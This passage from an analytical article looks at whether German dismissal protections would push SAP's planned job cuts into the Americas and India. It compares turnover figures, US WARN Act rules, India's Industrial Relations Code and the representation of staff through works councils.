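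The last row is unrealistic. In 2023, before the last big programme, SAP's staff turnover in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 4.1%. At that rate, about 1,100 people in Germany would leave in a year without any severance offer. SAP could leave their posts empty, although it is unclear whether those posts would count towards the 10,000 cuts.

Protection in Germany has a smaller effect on other countries if SAP can lower its target. Suppose SAP wants 2,400 cuts in Germany but only 1,400 people agree to go. With a fixed target, SAP has to make the other 1,000 cuts abroad, which raises the number there from 7,600 to 8,600. If it makes up only half the shortfall there, cuts abroad rise to 8,100 and the total falls to 9,500. If it accepts the whole shortfall, cuts abroad stay at 7,600 and the total falls to 9,000.

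Moving all of Germany's cuts to one region would be difficult. If SAP made cuts in proportion to staff, the Americas would lose about 2,500 jobs. If it spared Germany completely and moved all 2,400 German cuts to the Americas, that region would lose 4,900 jobs, or nearly 18% of its workforce.

### Where people left in the last round

SAP's original plan for 2024 put about 2,600 of 8,000 affected positions in Germany, nearly a third, although Germany had only about a quarter of the staff. SAP could not dismiss people in Germany, but this evidently did not lead it to avoid the country.

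More Germans then volunteered than SAP had planned for. Under the insider's rule, SAP would have cut fewer positions in other countries, but it raised the worldwide target instead. The plan affected 5,400 positions outside Germany. Subtracting the 3,479 German departures from the final total of 9,000 to 10,000 leaves about 5,500 to 6,500. This comparison is imperfect because the total includes people who retrained, while the German figure counts only those who left. If several hundred Germans retrained, the number outside Germany could have been slightly lower than planned. Even so, the figures show little sign of the relief for other countries that the insider describes.

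SAP has not published the exits by country, but its turnover rates give a rough idea:

| Turnover | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Americas | 7.7% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Asia-Pacific and Japan | 7.5% | 7.2% | 7.0% |

Compared with 2023, the Americas had about 1,500 extra departures in 2024. Europe, the Middle East and Africa had about 3,300 across 2024 and 2025, most of them in 2025, which is slightly more than in the Americas relative to the size of the workforce. Asia had no visible increase overall, though more people over 50 left there than before. These are estimates, and 2023 is an awkward baseline because SAP was also cutting jobs then.

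Exits in the Americas came a year earlier than most of those in Europe, which is consistent with the difference in employment law. An early wave of American departures might wrongly suggest that SAP was protecting its German staff, who were only leaving later.

Older employees accounted for much of the increase in both regions. In the Americas, 28.3% of employees over 50 left in 2024, and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 27.6% left in 2025. Such high rates suggest that SAP offered early retirement in both regions, though the figures do not separate voluntary departures from dismissals.

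### The rules in the United States

SAP could cut jobs much faster in the United States than in Germany. Most American employment is "at will", so either side can end it at any time for almost any lawful reason. SAP would not have to prove that AI had taken over someone's work, look for another post for that person, or consult a works council.

The main US federal rule on the timing of layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. It generally requires an employer with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or the closure of a site. A mass layoff is one in which, within 30 days, a single site loses at least 500 jobs, or at least 50 jobs if they make up a third or more of its staff. The employer must also notify the state and the local government, but it does not need their approval.

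In an office with 2,000 employees, SAP could therefore lay off 499 people without triggering the federal notice requirement, because that is only a quarter of the staff, but a 500th layoff would trigger it. Some layoffs within a 90-day period count together, so SAP could not safely split a large round into several small ones. People who retire or leave voluntarily do not count, although departures prompted by the employer often count under the European rules.

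Some states go further. California requires notice for 50 layoffs at a covered site, whatever share of the staff they represent. New York and New Jersey require 90 days' notice, and New Jersey also requires severance of one week's pay per year of service in a mass layoff. Someone with 12 years at SAP would get 12 weeks' pay in New Jersey, compared with six months' salary under a German social plan with a factor of 0.5.

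An employer that fails to give notice under the WARN Act can owe each employee up to 60 days' pay and benefits, but the layoff remains valid. Many American companies send people home immediately and pay them through the 60-day notice period.

Severance offers add another delay in the United States, where employers usually pay severance in return for a promise not to sue. If the offer goes to a group, employees aged 40 or over must have at least 45 days to consider giving up age discrimination claims, and seven days after signing to change their minds. The employer must also tell them the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of those it did not. These rules could matter at SAP if older employees again make up so many of the departures.

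If SAP gave notice in the United States on 28 January 2027, the hypothetical announcement date used earlier, the jobs could end on 29 March. Under the calendar for compulsory redundancies, a German employee with 12 years' service would leave on 31 October at the earliest. At JPMorgan's assumed cost of €12,500 a month, keeping each German job for those seven extra months would cost about €87,500. A manager who has to show savings in 2027 would therefore have a strong reason to start in the United States.

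### The rules in India

SAP's largest development site outside Germany is in Bengaluru, India. Indian law protects employees it classes as "workers" more than American law does, but it doesn't give them rights over a restructuring comparable to those of a German works council.

Under India's Industrial Relations Code, which replaced older legislation in November 2025, an employer dismissing a worker with at least a year's service must give one month's notice with reasons, or pay a month's wages instead. It must also inform the government and pay the worker 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service. It normally has to dismiss the most recently hired person in a category first, unless it records a reason for choosing someone else. Only factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers need government permission, so a software office does not.

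Fifteen days' pay per year of service is about the same rate as a German severance factor of 0.5. An engineer who has worked in Bengaluru for eight years would get roughly four months' pay, though at a much lower salary than in Germany. But managers and better-paid supervisors are not "workers" under the code, and whether a software engineer counts as a worker depends on the engineer's actual duties. Employees who don't count must rely mainly on their contracts.

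### Who speaks for staff outside Europe

Employee representatives have some reason to prefer cuts abroad, because they have no mandate outside Europe. At the end of 2025, staff in Germany had directly elected four of the nine employee members of the supervisory board, according to SAP's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report in Japan.

A works council member in Walldorf who agreed to 300 more job cuts in Germany to save American jobs would have trouble justifying that to the employees who vote in the next works council election.

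Some SAP employees outside Germany also have representation. SAP says that a works council, a union or a collective agreement covered 49% of its employees in 2025. Only 46% of its staff work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so at least about 2,500 of the covered employees must work in other regions, where they may have rights under local law.

### Why SAP may not simply shift the cuts

Product teams work at particular sites, so SAP can't easily cut jobs at one site in place of jobs at another. According to SAP's *Global Company Information*, the company has more than 100 development locations worldwide. If SAP stops developing a product that a team in Walldorf maintains, the employees it no longer needs are in Walldorf. Dismissing engineers in Bengaluru who work on another product would leave SAP with too few people there and still too many in Walldorf. SAP could retrain the Walldorf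 team to take over the Bengaluru team's work, but that would take time and might delay products customers are waiting for.

Sales jobs have similar limits. A salesperson in Munich may not speak a Brazilian customer's language or understand American public contracts. SAP could more easily move central work such as marketing analysis, which staff can do from almost anywhere.

A job cut also saves less in India than in Germany. If a developer cost SAP €150,000 a year in Germany and €50,000 in India, to use illustrative round figures, SAP would need three cuts in India to save as much as one in Germany. If SAP's target is an amount of money, moving German cuts to India would be a poor way to reach it. Moving them to the United States would make more sense financially, because software salaries there are high.

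The cost of voluntary exits, however, gives SAP a reason to cut fewer jobs in Germany. The 2024 programme cost about €320,000 per affected position, and long-serving employees in Germany can expect larger payments than most people elsewhere. SAP could respond by making fewer offers in Germany and more cuts abroad. It could also drop some German cuts as too expensive, which would reduce the total number of cuts.

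Recent hiring suggests a slower shift abroad. In 2025, SAP's development staff shrank by 230 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and grew by 437 in Asia. Cornelißen cites heise's figure of about 15,000 jobs added since the 2024 programme. If SAP keeps replacing developers who retire in Germany with new ones in Bengaluru, work will move abroad without any dismissals, so a ban on dismissals in Germany would not stop it.

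### What SAP would have to disclose in January 2027

To show whether protection in Germany would move cuts abroad, SAP would have to publish the planned cuts by country and function. It would also have to say whether the figures include posts it intends to refill elsewhere, and whether the total depends on how many employees in Germany volunteer to leave. A worldwide total or a breakdown by SAP's usual three regions would not be enough. If SAP announced a fixed total and left the division between countries open, the insider's account would look much stronger.

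Even a full breakdown in January would not show whether German protection had moved any cuts abroad, because outsiders would also need the country targets from before the talks. If the German target fell by 500 and the American target rose by about as much in the same departments, a shift would be the obvious explanation. If only the German target fell, the works council would have saved those jobs without moving the cuts abroad.

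SAP is unlikely to publish its earlier targets, but some other evidence will become available. Many American states publish WARN notices, which list the site and the number of people affected, so the first American figures could appear within days of any large layoff. SAP's regional turnover rates for 2027 should follow in early 2028, although in the last round of cuts most of the European exits came a year after the American ones.
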